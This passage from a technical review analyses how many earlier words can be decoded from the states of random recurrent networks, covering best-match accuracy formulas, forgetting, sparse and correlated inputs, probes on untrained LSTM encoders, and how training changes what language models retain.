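For large N the scores are close to normally distributed. Let z be the deviation of the correct word's score from its average, in units of the crosstalk. One rival scores lower with probability Φ(z + s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All D − 1 rivals score lower with probability Φ(z + s) raised to the power D − 1, if their scores are independent. Averaging over z gives the accuracy:

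P = ∫ φ(z) [Φ(z + s)]ᴰ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the normal density. If s is 0, the integral equals 1/D, the accuracy of a random guess.

For 500 units and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the formula gives:

| Words in the state, M | s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.07 | 99.98% |
| 20 | 5.00 | 95% |
| 50 | 3.16 | 47% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 17% |

A random guess is right 0.1% of the time. The same 500 units could not linearly reconstruct the one-hot vector of a single word, because that takes 999 directions. With 1,000 units, 40 words would be decodable at 95% accuracy, but at most two 500-number vectors could be fully reconstructed.

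Frady and colleagues also give a version for small M, in which the correct word's score has slightly less noise than the rivals' because one of the M overlaps is with the word itself. Their formula swaps the two standard deviations, and Kleyko and colleagues repeat the error. With the order corrected, the accuracy at M = 10 rises from 99.98% to 99.99%, so the simpler formula is good enough here.

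A rougher formula shows how the reach depends on the vocabulary. The difference between the scores of the correct word and one rival has mean s and variance 2, in units of the crosstalk. The rival therefore wins with probability Φ(−s/√2), which is at most half of exp(−s²/4). Adding this over all rivals gives an error rate E of about (D − 1)/2 × exp(−s²/4), and solving for M gives

M ≈ N / (4 ln((D − 1)/(2E)))

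For N = 500, D = 1,000 and E = 0.05, the rough formula gives 13.6 words, compared with 20 from the full formula, because it overstates the error. In both formulas, the reach is proportional to N. The vocabulary size enters only through its logarithm, so by the rough formula, going from 1,000 words to 30,000 reduces the reach by about a quarter.

Frady and colleagues found that the full formula closely matched simulations of five ways of building the network: random signs with a permutation for W, Gaussian word vectors, two versions with complex numbers, and random orthogonal matrices. They also calculated how much information the decoder retrieves about the whole sequence. This amount is highest when individual words are often wrong, because a longer list with errors can contain more information than a short one without. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per unit for 27 symbols and exceeds 0.5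 for large vocabularies. In the example above, the 20 words at 95% accuracy and the 50 words at 47% both give about 0.37 bits per unit.

### What shortens the list

A network that reads an endless stream has to forget, or crosstalk would grow without limit. If W has a spectral radius ρ below 1 and is otherwise orthogonal, the trace of a word at lag k shrinks to ρᵏ, the variance of the crosstalk settles at 1/(N(1 − ρ²)), and

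s(k) = ρᵏ √(N(1 − ρ²))

With 500 units and 1,000 words, the best ρ is about 0.93, which lets the network name words from about seven steps back with 95% accuracy. The network without decay held 20 words at that accuracy, but only because it started from zero and stopped after the twentieth word. Frady and colleagues show that decay never helps for a sentence of known length.

Saturation makes a network forget in much the same way as a spectral radius below 1. In one network that has been analysed, the units are linear up to a limit of ±κ and constant beyond it, the word vectors are random signs, and W is a permutation. When κ is large, this network forgets about as fast as a linear one in which traces shrink by a factor of e every ⅔κ² steps. At κ = 5 the exact expression gives 19 steps, equivalent to a spectral radius of about 0.95. Tanh units behaved similarly.

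Noise in the units harms best-match decoding less than it harms the exact linear readouts discussed earlier, because best match never subtracts nearly equal activations and so does not amplify small errors. If the noise that enters each unit at each step has a tenth of the variance of a word vector's entries, N/M falls by a factor of 1.1, as if 9% of the units had been removed.

Two assumptions matter more for real encoders. The first is that W preserves lengths and scatters directions, as an orthogonal matrix does. With Gaussian weights, old words become concentrated in a few directions that recent words also occupy, so the formula is probably too optimistic. The second is that the word vectors are unrelated. If two words have vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the gap between their scores halves, while the noise in the difference shrinks only by a factor of √2. At M = 20 in the example,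 the chance that one particular wrong word scores higher than the correct one rises from 0.02% to 0.6%. Pretrained vectors place related words close together, so an encoder that uses them should confuse those words more often than the formula predicts.

The simplified formula requires the entries to have a mean of zero. Frady and colleagues present it as valid for any distribution of the entries, but all their examples have zero mean. If W is a permutation and the entries share a positive mean, the sum of M vectors has a constant part that grows in proportion to M and adds a large random amount to every candidate's score.

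### Trained readouts and saturating units

A probe learns its weights from examples, while best match computes them directly from W and the word vectors. Regression can do better by using the inverse of C to cancel crosstalk. According to Frady and colleagues, this helps only when the number of combinations of word and lag, MD, is at most about the number of units, N. The directions for those combinations can then all be independent, so a linear readout can separate them. This is the same N/d limit, applied to one-hot inputs. With 500 units and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, remembering even one word exceeds it.

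In November 2025, Kleyko and colleagues published a theory that also covers trained readouts and tanh units. It reduces to the formula above when the candidates' scores are independent and all rivals are alike. It handles words of unequal frequency by weighting each word's accuracy by how often the word occurs.

Whether the theory can predict accuracy from the network's settings alone depends on the network and the readout. For best match, it can do so for all five types of network tested if W is a permutation, but only for the two linear types if W is a random orthogonal matrix. For regression readouts, it never can. One must first fit the readout, measure the means and covariances of its scores, and put those into the theory, so the theory can only describe a probe that has already been trained. A simpler version that ignores correlations between scores overestimates the accuracy of regression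 readouts.

The thirty variants combine two kinds of W, five kinds of network and three kinds of readout. Six of these combinations cannot be tested, because one of the readouts, which uses a covariance matrix computed from the weights, exists only for linear networks.

In their comparison of readouts in linear networks with 256 units, using the inverse covariance improved accuracy greatly for an alphabet of 8 symbols but only slightly for one of 128. Regression needed far more data as the alphabet grew. After 65,536 training sequences, it nearly matched the simpler of two covariance-based readouts for 32 symbols, equalled plain best match for 64, and was less accurate than best match for 128. A probe for thousands of words may therefore miss information in the state because it has too few training examples for its many weights.

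Kleyko and colleagues also found that a tanh network with 256 units stored the most total information at a spectral radius of 1 and the smallest input scale. As the input scale increased, the best spectral radius rose above 1 by about the same amount. In a separate test, they used the theory to predict how many units a network needs to recall a short signal after a string of 5 to 100 distractors. The number grew exponentially with the length of the string, and measured sizes were only slightly above the predictions. The formula for s(k) explains this growth in the linear case: at a fixed ρ of 0.99, keeping s(k) constant takes about 2% more units per additional step.

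### Sparse and low-rank inputs

When an input contains far fewer independent numbers than its length suggests, a suitable decoder can recover more numbers than the network has units. Ganguli and Sompolinsky argued this for a single channel in 2010, using an annealed approximation. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (Charles, Yin and Rozell, 2016) proved it for many channels and exact dynamics. The network in that paper is linear, the eigenvalues of W lie at random positions on the unit circle, and the input weights are Gaussian. The input is a table of T steps by d channels, or Td numbers.

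Their first result concerns sparse inputs. The table must be a weighted sum of only K patterns from a known set of Td patterns, such as single entries or short bursts. Leaving out factors for the permitted distortion and probability of failure, the network needs

N ≥ C K μ² log⁵(Td)

units, where C is an unspecified constant. N depends on the number of patterns in use and only weakly on the length of the input. The decoder searches for the sparsest input that is compatible with the state. This is not a linear readout, so the result does not contradict the limit of N.

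The factor μ measures how closely the patterns resemble pure oscillations. In the coordinates of W's eigenvectors, each component of the state rotates at one fixed frequency and accumulates the part of the input at that frequency. An input made of a few oscillations leaves most components near zero. For such inputs, μ² grows in proportion to the length, and the advantage disappears.

The second result concerns tables of rank R, in which every channel is a mixture of the same R underlying signals. The condition is

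N ≥ c R (T + μ²d) log³(Td)

where c is another constant and μ now measures how closely the R signals resemble oscillations. Here the number of units has to grow with the number of steps, so what can exceed N is the count of numbers Td. The number of steps cannot. This case also differs from word vectors that all lie in one known subspace, which a linear readout can exploit by itself. In the theorem the R signals may differ from one input to the next, and the decoder has to find them.

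Charles and colleagues tested both results on inputs with 40 channels and 100 steps, or 4,000 numbers each, and a small amount of noise. They recovered sparse inputs accurately from fewer than 4,000 units when the patterns were single entries or Haar wavelets (simple step-shaped bursts). For patterns made of cosines, the error was about 100% whenever N was below 4,000. Results for low-rank inputs were similar. The theorems establish how the required network size scales, but at this size the simulations are better evidence. For Td = 4,000, log⁵(Td) is about 39,000 and log³(Td) about 570 with natural logarithms, so with constants of 1 the theorems' conditions would require many more than 4,000 units.

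Text is sparse in the sense that a sequence of M one-hot vectors has only M nonzero entries out of MD. The required number of units is therefore proportional to M, up to logarithmic factors, as in best-match decoding. But every step of a text contains a word, so K equals the number of steps, and sparse recovery cannot recover a sequence longer than N. It could do so only if most steps were empty, a case that Frady and colleagues also treat. If a symbol arrives with probability p at each step, only the symbols that arrive cause crosstalk, and s becomes √(N/(Mp)). They caution that this formula is too optimistic for very long sequences, where the directions that W produces are no longer independent.

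### Correlated inputs

All the limits so far count independent inputs. When the inputs are correlated, the sum of m(k) can exceed N even for a linear readout, because recovering one input also recovers part of its neighbours. Gonon and colleagues prove the bound

MC ≤ N (1 + 2(|r₁| + |r₂| + …))

where rⱼ is the correlation between inputs j steps apart. It holds for linear and nonlinear networks that receive one number per step, provided that the statistics of the input do not change over time and C has an inverse. For independent inputs all the correlations are zero and the bound returns to N.

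The extra capacity comes from correlations between inputs, as a single unit shows. Suppose inputs j steps apart have correlation e^(−0.1j), which is 0.90 for neighbours and 0.37 at ten steps. If the unit has no recurrent connection, its activation is just the current input. The best readout for lag k scales that activation down and recovers a fraction m(k) = e^(−0.2k) of the variance of the input k steps back, which is 0.82 at lag 1, 0.37 at lag 5 and 0.14 at lag 10. The memory capacity is 5.5, although the state holds only one input.

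Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, derives the capacity for any strength of the unit's connection to itself. The capacity rises as the unit retains more of its past and is largest in the limit where it retains everything. Marzen prints this limit as coth(e^(α/2)), where α is the rate at which the correlation fades, but the formula it is derived from gives coth(α/2). For α = 0.1 that is 20.0, which equals the bound of Gonon and colleagues for one unit. In this limit the state is an average over the entire past and the share recovered for any individual input tends to zero, so a network can have a capacity of 20 even if no single input can be recovered well from it.

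Marzen also measured how well the same networks predict future inputs by summing the squared correlations between forecasts and those inputs. For the input above, this predictive capacity is largest, at 4.5, when the unit holds only the latest input, and it falls to zero in the limit that maximizes memory. Adding units cannot raise predictive capacity past a limit set by the input's correlations, whereas memory capacity keeps growing with N. Language models are trained to predict, so training could make earlier words harder to decode than they were with the random initial weights. However, Marzen's results cover only small networks that receive one number per step and do not show that this happens with text.

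### A guess from the neighbours

Words have no simple correlations, but the same effect occurs. If the current word is "York", a good guess for the previous one is "New", and a probe can make that guess from a state that contains only "York". Let F(k) be the accuracy of the best guess at the word k steps back given only the current word. It equals the probability of the most likely earlier word for each current word, averaged over current words in proportion to how often they occur. Computing F(k) requires only corpus counts, not a network.

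At long lags, F(k) levels off at the frequency of the most common word in the language rather than at 1/D, because that word is the best guess once the current word is uninformative. If the most common word made up 6% of the text, the floor would be 6%, compared with 0.1% for a random choice from 1,000 words.

Dependence between words barely changes the crosstalk calculation, which relies on the randomness of the word vectors and not on that of the sentence. The accuracy formula therefore still applies to a best-match decoder that ignores context. A trained probe can add context to the scores. For example, in the network with 500 units and 50 words in the state, best match is right 47% of the time. If the neighbouring words narrow the possibilities to 20 equally likely candidates, guessing among them would be right 5% of the time, but best match among them is right 88% of the time. Subtracting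 a guessing rate from a probe's accuracy therefore does not isolate memory, because context can add much more than that rate, in this case 41 points rather than 5.

A probe's accuracy at lag k must exceed F(k) to count as evidence that the state retains anything beyond the current word. Even then, the target word itself may not have left a usable trace. A network that held the last three words perfectly and nothing older could beat F(5) by using all three to guess the word five steps back. To rule this out, the probe must be compared with the best guess from every word after the target, which requires running a language model backwards over the text instead of using a table of counts.

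## Decoding earlier words from untrained recurrent text encoders

Fitting a probe to identify earlier words from the state of an untrained encoder tests memory theory directly on text. Zhang and Bowman (2018) fitted such probes as a control in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, which compared how much recurrent networks learn about grammar from different training tasks and used encoders with random weights as a baseline. The probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained encoders than from any of the trained ones.

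### Encoders and probes

Their encoders were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with gates that control how much old activity each unit keeps. Each encoder had two layers, and in each layer 500 units read the sentence left to right and another 500 read it right to left. The state at any word therefore consists of 1,000 numbers per layer and reflects words on both sides of it.

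Zhang and Bowman trained encoders of this size to translate English into German, to reproduce their own input (autoencoding) and to predict neighbouring sentences (skip-thought). They also trained pairs of forward and backward language models and joined the states of each pair. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, but the largest for translation had 5 million. For the untrained encoders, they drew every weight uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the default in their software, and set all biases to zero.

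The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each predicted a label from the state of one encoder layer at one word. In one task, the label was the word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. In another, it was the word's supertag in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which specifies how the word combines with the words around it. There are 1,327 supertags, and choosing the right one depends much more on context.

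### Tagging with random weights

The tagging baseline assigned each word its most common tag in the probe's training data, regardless of context. The table gives the percent accuracy of the untrained encoder's first layer, this baseline, and the better layer of the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task and share of the probe's training data | Untrained encoder | Most frequent tag | Language model |
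|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 93.7 | 89.9 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 90.5 | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 74.5 | 81.8 | 94.8 |
| CCG supertag, 100% | 85.4 | 71.6 | 93.1 |
| CCG supertag, 10% | 77.0 | 68.3 | 90.1 |
| CCG supertag, 1% | 60.9 | 62.3 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder was 3 points behind the language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. It still beat the best left-to-right language model on supertags (84.9%), probably because half of its units had read the words that follow.

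With 1% of the data, fewer than 500 sentences, the untrained encoder fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline, by a wide margin for parts of speech but only slightly for supertags. A second untrained encoder reached 62.0% on supertags, almost level with the baseline. At this data size, the probe did better on parts of speech without the recurrent layer, reaching 79.1% from the random word vectors alone.

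Zhang and Bowman suggest that, given enough examples, a probe on random states learns to identify the neighbouring words and memorizes which tags go with which combinations. The theory explains why this takes so much data. In a random state, "cat" and "dog" leave traces in unrelated directions, so the probe learns nothing about one from examples of the other. Each context word also adds crosstalk that the probe must learn to ignore. Training the encoder gives related words similar vectors, so a probe can generalize from a few examples.

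Accuracy on the full data hides most of this difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore scores a probe by its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. This number rises when the probe needs many examples to learn the task. Description lengths differed greatly between ELMo, a trained LSTM language model, and a copy with random orthonormal matrices in place of all weights above the word vectors.

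### Naming the neighbours

To test the memorization hypothesis, Zhang and Bowman fitted probes that took the state at one word and predicted the word a fixed number of steps away. With a shift of −2, for example, the probe predicted "I" from the state at "NLP" in "I love NLP". The text came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Following *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), they limited the targets to the roughly 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times.

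This choice makes guessing much less of a problem because it excludes the most common words, such as "the" and "of". Each target occurs at least 100 times, so the set contains at least 100,000 occurrences, and no single target can account for more than about 1% of them. A probe could still use neighbouring words to guess, but it could not score well by always naming the most common word.

All trained encoders did worse than the untrained ones on this task. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained encoders' success at tagging does not come from word identity alone. Their argument is sound, because the probe had less access to neighbouring words in the trained encoders' states and still tagged better, so those states must contain something else useful for tagging.

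In both trained and untrained encoders, the first layer was better for decoding a word's immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better for more distant words. This difference was especially clear in the untrained encoders. Zhang and Bowman also tested random encoders with up to four layers, and found that accuracy peaked sharply around the current word in the lower layers and was flatter in the upper ones.

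### The LSTM at its initial weights

The theory can be applied to these encoders because an LSTM with such small weights is almost a linear network. The derivation that follows does not come from Zhang and Bowman or any other paper. It combines their settings with the LSTM equations, which for one layer and one reading direction are

c(t) = f(t) ∘ c(t−1) + i(t) ∘ tanh(W h(t−1) + U a(t))

h(t) = o(t) ∘ tanh(c(t))

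Here a(t) is the vector of the current word and ∘ multiplies two lists element by element. The cell c(t) stores one number per unit, and h(t) is the activity that the probe reads. The forget gate f(t) sets how much of its cell each unit keeps. The input gate i(t) sets how much new material enters, and the output gate o(t) sets how much of the cell shows up in h(t). Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from h(t−1) and a(t) with separate weights. For the forget gate,

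f(t) = σ(W_f h(t−1) + U_f a(t) + b_f), where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ)

With a bias b_f of zero and small weights, the argument of σ is close to 0, and σ(0) = 0.5. A number drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058. If the 500 numbers in each word vector come from the same range, the argument has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and about 95% of the gate values lie between 0.46 and 0.54. The cells hold values of about ±0.05, where tanh is practically linear. Setting all gates to 0.5 and removing tanh gives

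c(t) ≈ (0.5 I + 0.25 W) c(t−1) + 0.5 U a(t)

The term 0.5 I is the half of its cell state that each unit keeps. The factor 0.25 comes from the output gate and the input gate, which each halve the activity that returns to the cell through W.

This is the linear state equation again, with 0.5 I + 0.25 W as the recurrent matrix. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of W fill a disc around zero with a radius of 0.058 × √500, or about 1.29. Multiplying by 0.25 and adding 0.5 moves them into a disc around 0.5 with a radius of 0.32. The spectral radius is therefore about 0.82, so the effect of the starting state dies out.

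Results from random-matrix theory agree with this picture. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) proved that when activity is near zero, the eigenvalues of a related network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), evenly fill a disc centred on the value of the gate that retains old activity. Zero biases and Zhang and Bowman's weights would give a GRU the same centre of 0.5 and radius of 0.32. For LSTMs, *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives a critical gain of 2 when the output-gate bias is zero and the input and forget gates add up to 1, as they do here. The gain is the radius of W's eigenvalue disc, and the approximate equation gives the same threshold, because 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Zhang and Bowman's encoders have a gain of 1.29, well below this threshold. But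 with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the gain grows with the square root of the number of units, so it would reach 2 at 1,200 units per direction.

### How fast the trace of a word fades

After k steps, the matrix 0.5 I + 0.25 W has multiplied the vector that a word added to the cell k times. Expanding the product gives a sum of powers of W. For a large random W and a small number of steps, the vectors that these powers produce are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. If the trace has length 1 when the word arrives, its squared length at lag k is the sum over j from 0 to k of

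[k!/(j!(k−j)!) × 0.5ᵏ⁻ʲ × 0.323ʲ]²

The resulting lengths are 0.60 at lag 1, 0.42 at lag 2, 0.32 at lag 3, 0.19 at lag 5 and 0.06 at lag 10. The decay is roughly geometric but slows with lag. The first step multiplies the length by 0.60 and the fifth by 0.78, and the factor approaches 0.82 because the components with the largest eigenvalues decay most slowly.

*An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) gives a simpler account of the same initialization, in which small random weights effectively set the forget gate to 0.5 and so halve the training signal at every step. Repeated halving would leave about a thousandth of the trace after ten steps. The path through W keeps about 60 times as much, because some of the eigenvalues spread around 0.5 are much larger than 0.5.

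The accuracy formula for best-match decoding gives a rough prediction from these lengths. The word at lag 3 contributes 5.6% of the state's variance, compared with 2.0% at lag 5 and 0.2% at lag 10. If crosstalk spreads evenly over the 500 dimensions, a decoder with 1,000 candidate words would identify the correct one 97% of the time at lag 3, 47% at lag 5 and 2% at lag 10.

Even spreading is a best case for this decoder, because independent random weights crowd old words together with recent ones. The word vectors entering the cell also overlap more than independent random vectors would, because each is a shared matrix U times a vector of only 500 numbers. If this doubled the variance of the crosstalk, accuracy at lag 5 would fall from 47% to 17%. The theory therefore supports a useful reach of at most about three to five words in each direction for the first layer.

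The prediction depends on the initialization. Jozefowicz and colleagues recommend a forget-gate bias of 1 or 2, so that the gate starts close to 1. A bias of 1 moves the forget gate to 0.73 and the right edge of the eigenvalue disc to 1.05. Under the linear approximation, activity would then grow, and saturation would determine the memory. Halving the range of the weights to ±0.05 would make words fade faster, because the disc radius would fall to 0.16 and the largest eigenvalue to about 0.66.

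### What a second layer adds

In a stack of recurrent layers, each layer takes the activity of the layer below as its input. Suppose for a moment that there are no random recurrent weights, so that each cell just halves its content at every step. A word that arrived k steps ago can have moved from the first layer to the second at any of k + 1 moments. Whichever moment it was, the word has been through k halvings since it arrived, some in the first layer and the rest in the second. The k + 1 contributions add up to

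(k + 1) × 0.5ᵏ

with the scale set to 1 at lag 0. The first layer's trace goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and the second layer's goes 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5. By lag 5 the second layer has 0.19 of the current word's trace, while the first has 0.03.

The random recurrent weights reduce this advantage because they turn the trace in different directions in the two layers, so the k + 1 contributions no longer point the same way. At lag 5 the second layer multiplies the first layer's relative trace by 3.7 instead of 6, and at lag 10 by 5.1 instead of 11. Recurrent weights also slow the decay in both layers.

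Bidirectional encoders add one more complication. In the usual design, the second layer's left-to-right units read both directions of the first layer, so they also receive traces of words that come later in the sentence. Extending the calculation to this case gives the following shares of the variance of the left-to-right half of each layer:

| Steps back | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
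| 0 (current word) | 56% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Words to the right of the current one account for another 17% of the variance in the second layer. The current word and its immediate neighbour account for a larger share of the variance in the first layer than in the second, while words two or more steps back account for a larger share in the second. Random matrices mix the second layer's word vectors once more, which increases their overlaps, so the second layer may become the better one to probe only somewhat further back.

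Without recurrent weights, the fourth layer's trace of the word k steps back is (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6 × 0.5ᵏ, which is largest at k = 2 and k = 3. An upper layer can therefore hold a stronger trace of a word from a few steps ago than of the current one.

Gallicchio (2018), in *Short-term Memory of Deep RNN*, found the same pattern for independent random numbers. He stacked ten untrained layers of 100 tanh units each and fitted a separate linear readout to every layer. At a spectral radius of 0.9, memory capacity, counting only lags of 1 or more, rose from 22.2 in the first layer to 50.1 in the tenth. The first layer retained almost nothing beyond 30 steps, while the tenth still retained some information at 60. Lower layers recalled recent inputs better, and the memory function peaked at longer lags in higher layers. With a spectral radius above 1, where the networks tended to be chaotic,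 higher layers remembered less.

Every layer has a memory capacity limit of 100, and stacking layers cannot raise it. The first layer falls far short of this limit because of saturation and because some directions in its state are too weak to use. Stacking apparently brings some of the older inputs back into stronger directions.

### Predicted and measured profiles

As predicted, Zhang and Bowman found that nearby words are the easiest to identify, that accuracy falls off more slowly in higher layers, and that the first layer is better for immediate neighbours and the second for words further away. The last result is the most informative, since almost any account of a network that forgets would predict that nearby words are easiest.

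Even so, the change of layer is weak evidence for the particular recurrence 0.5 I + 0.25 W. Zhang and Bowman saw the same change in trained encoders, whose gates have moved away from 0.5, so it may follow from stacking recurrent layers of any kind. Testing the recurrence would require networks with different weight ranges or forget-gate biases, for which the theory predicts different decay rates.

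A numerical comparison is also difficult. Zhang and Bowman present their word-identity results as curves, for a single range of initial weights. Their probe has a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so it could in principle recover more than a linear probe. It could also recover less, because the activations in h(t) are only about ±0.025 and the probe has to learn from a limited amount of newspaper text. Guessing from neighbouring words would raise its accuracy. The curves do not separate these effects.

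### Training as forgetting

The theory explains why neighbouring words can be decoded from an untrained encoder's states, but not why training makes this decoding less accurate. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, offer an explanation based on the information bottleneck, in which a network trained to predict an output keeps the information in its input that helps predict it and discards the rest. On this account, training on next-word prediction makes a network lose details of past words that do not help predict the next one. An untrained network has no objective that favours discarding those details.

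Their evidence comes from Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence. They trained the same six-layer architecture as a left-to-right language model, as a masked language model (which fills in hidden words) and as a translation encoder. They collected each layer's vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent word pieces and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. The mutual information between cluster and word estimates how much a layer's vectors reveal about the current word. This information fell from layer to layer in the left-to-right model, and fell much less in the translation encoder, which must preserve the words for the decoder. In the masked model it fell and then rose again in the top two layers, where the model reconstructs the word.

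The previous word also became less important towards the top of the left-to-right model, while information about the next word built up. Since the architecture and data were the same, these differences are good evidence that the objective determines what a network discards. They are weaker evidence about Zhang and Bowman's result, because Voita and colleagues compared three trained models and did not measure how much of this information random weights would have kept.

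Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders are hard to reconcile with this explanation. An autoencoder must reproduce every word, so every word is relevant to its task. Without attention, its decoder receives only the encoder's final states, yet it still reproduced sentences almost perfectly. Those states must therefore have retained information about each word from at least one reading direction. But Zhang and Bowman report that all trained encoders, apparently including these, were worse than random ones at identifying neighbouring words.

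Training may change the form in which a network stores words as well as the amount it stores. An autoencoder's decoder learns together with the encoder and can adapt to a complicated code that a probe with one hidden layer may not find. The LSTM also passes its cell state to the decoder, while the probe receives only h(t). In the untrained network, h(t) is almost exactly half the cell state and every word lies in a fixed direction, which suits a probe well. A lower probe score after training can therefore mean either that the network no longer stores a word or that the word has become harder to decode.

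Training can also make earlier words harder to decode by saturating units or by giving related words similar vectors, which are easier to confuse. The untrained encoder almost entirely avoids saturation because its weights are small, and its random word vectors have no systematic similarities. A trained encoder may therefore score lower on word identity for reasons other than forgetting what is irrelevant to its objective.

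Results from ELMo, another trained LSTM, are consistent with the forgetting account. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) tested whether a probe could identify the subject or verb of a five-word sentence from each word's vector. ELMo encoded a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector, while BERT and GPT, both Transformers, spread it fairly evenly over the vectors of the other words that had access to it.

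### Evidence from 2026

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied the OLMo2 family of Transformer language models using versions saved throughout training. They estimated how much information the models' vectors carried about the input tokens (words or pieces of words) and about the output tokens to be predicted. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the output rose first. Later, information about the input fell while information about the output held roughly steady, as the information bottleneck predicts. A model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but did not meaningfully compress the input information afterwards.

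This supports the idea that prolonged training on prediction removes input information. However, the fall begins from a peak that training produced, so it does not show that a trained model ends up with less input information than it had at its random initial weights. The estimator is also coarse. It scales each vector to length 1 and assigns it, with graded weights, to nearby directions from a random set. Weak traces of earlier words barely change which directions are nearest, so the estimate would miss much of what a probe could read from an untrained model's state.

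*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) included untrained models. Badger passed 512 tokens of web text through a frozen model and trained a second network to reconstruct all of them from the last token's vector in the final layer. He used Transformers with vectors of 512 numbers and masked mixers, a related architecture without attention, with vectors of 1,024.

| Frozen model | Tokens recovered, mixer | Tokens recovered, Transformer |
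|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Trained to predict the next token | 5.48% | 5.01% |
| Trained to reproduce its input | 77% | 34% |

Training on next-token prediction slightly increased how much the decoder could recover, the opposite of what Zhang and Bowman found. Pretrained models did barely better at this length, with BERT large, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model all scoring between 5.3% and 6.0%.

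But this test is probably too hard to detect any memory in the untrained models. The two models have different architectures and vector sizes, yet their scores agree to the second decimal, as expected if both decoders had learned to always name the most common token. Best-match theory also predicts almost no recall. With 512 tokens mixed equally into 512 numbers, the gap between the correct token's score and a rival's is only as large as the crosstalk, so a decoder choosing among about 8,000 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. The mixer's larger vector would raise this only to about 1%.

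Badger's experiment therefore does not contradict Zhang and Bowman's, which tested recovery of one word at a time from a few steps away. But the gap between 5% and 77% for mixers shows how much the training objective matters. The architecture can store most of a 512-token passage in a single vector, but training it to predict the next token does little to encourage this.

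## Decoding sentence length and position from untrained recurrent networks

A network that reads one word per step takes as many steps as the sentence has words. The memory function m(k) contains no information about this number, because its value at each lag does not depend on how long the network has been running.

### Why memory capacity ignores position

The definition of memory capacity assumes an input sequence with no starting point. Ballarin and colleagues, for instance, define it for a sequence that extends infinitely into the past, with variances and covariances that do not change over time. Singh and colleagues note that many analyses of reservoirs tacitly assume unchanging input statistics. With i.i.d. inputs and an infinite past, the state at step 5 has the same probability distribution as the state at step 500, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell the two apart. Better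 recall would not help, because even a delay line that stores its last 100 inputs perfectly holds 100 inputs at every step, and those inputs carry no information about how many came before them.

Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima (2019), in *A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems*, point out that a system's state generally depends on the inputs so far, the starting state and the time. Standard information processing capacity counts only functions of the inputs, so they added functions of time, and products of time and past inputs, as targets. In one of their examples, a system rotates at constant speed while random inputs push it towards or away from the centre. Its coordinates contain past inputs multiplied by a cosine of the time, and the extended measure assigns capacity to these products. A network that has just started also uses part of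 its capacity to represent time.

### How the average state drifts

Suppose that the state starts at zero and the inputs are independent, with average μ and standard deviation σ. After t steps the unrolled state has t terms, and its average is

μ(v + Wv + W²v + … + Wᵗ⁻¹v)

As t grows, this sum approaches a steady value, x̄. The terms missing after t steps are μ(Wᵗv + Wᵗ⁺¹v + …) = Wᵗx̄. For large t, this gap shrinks like ρᵗ, where ρ is the spectral radius of W. The average state therefore differs clearly between early positions but is almost the same at all late positions.

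The drift depends on μ. When the inputs average zero, x̄ is zero and the average state does not change. Theorists usually assume zero-mean inputs, as *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) does in defining capacity. The state's variance still grows from zero to its steady level, which a probe with a hidden layer can use but a linear readout cannot.

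In text encoders, U times the average word vector takes the place of μv. Common words dominate that average, so it is rarely exactly zero, even when the word vectors are drawn symmetrically around zero. Biases also cause drift, because a constant added to every unit acts like a constant input.

The memory function reappears here. Between steps t and t + 1, the average state moves by μWᵗv. Measured against the steady covariance of the state, the squared length of this move is

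(μ/σ)² m(t)

The squared separation between positions t and t + 1 under a linear readout is thus the readout's capacity to recover an input from t steps back, multiplied by (μ/σ)², which depends only on the input. In a noiseless linear network of full capacity, these squared separations sum to (μ/σ)²N over all positions. The limit on decoding position therefore depends on both memory capacity and μ/σ. The formula understates the separation at early steps, when the state has not yet reached its full variance.

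A delay line is the simplest example of this connection. All its units start at zero, and the average of unit k jumps to μ at step k. The drift therefore lasts N steps, until every unit has reached its steady average, even though the spectral radius is zero.

### One unit with a spectral radius of 0.9

Suppose a single linear unit keeps 0.9 of its activation at each step and receives inputs with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Variation in the inputs is noise that obscures position. After t steps, the unit's mean activation is 10(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and its variance is 0.25(1 − 0.81ᵗ)/0.19.

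| Step | Average activation | Standard deviation | Move to the next average | Move in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
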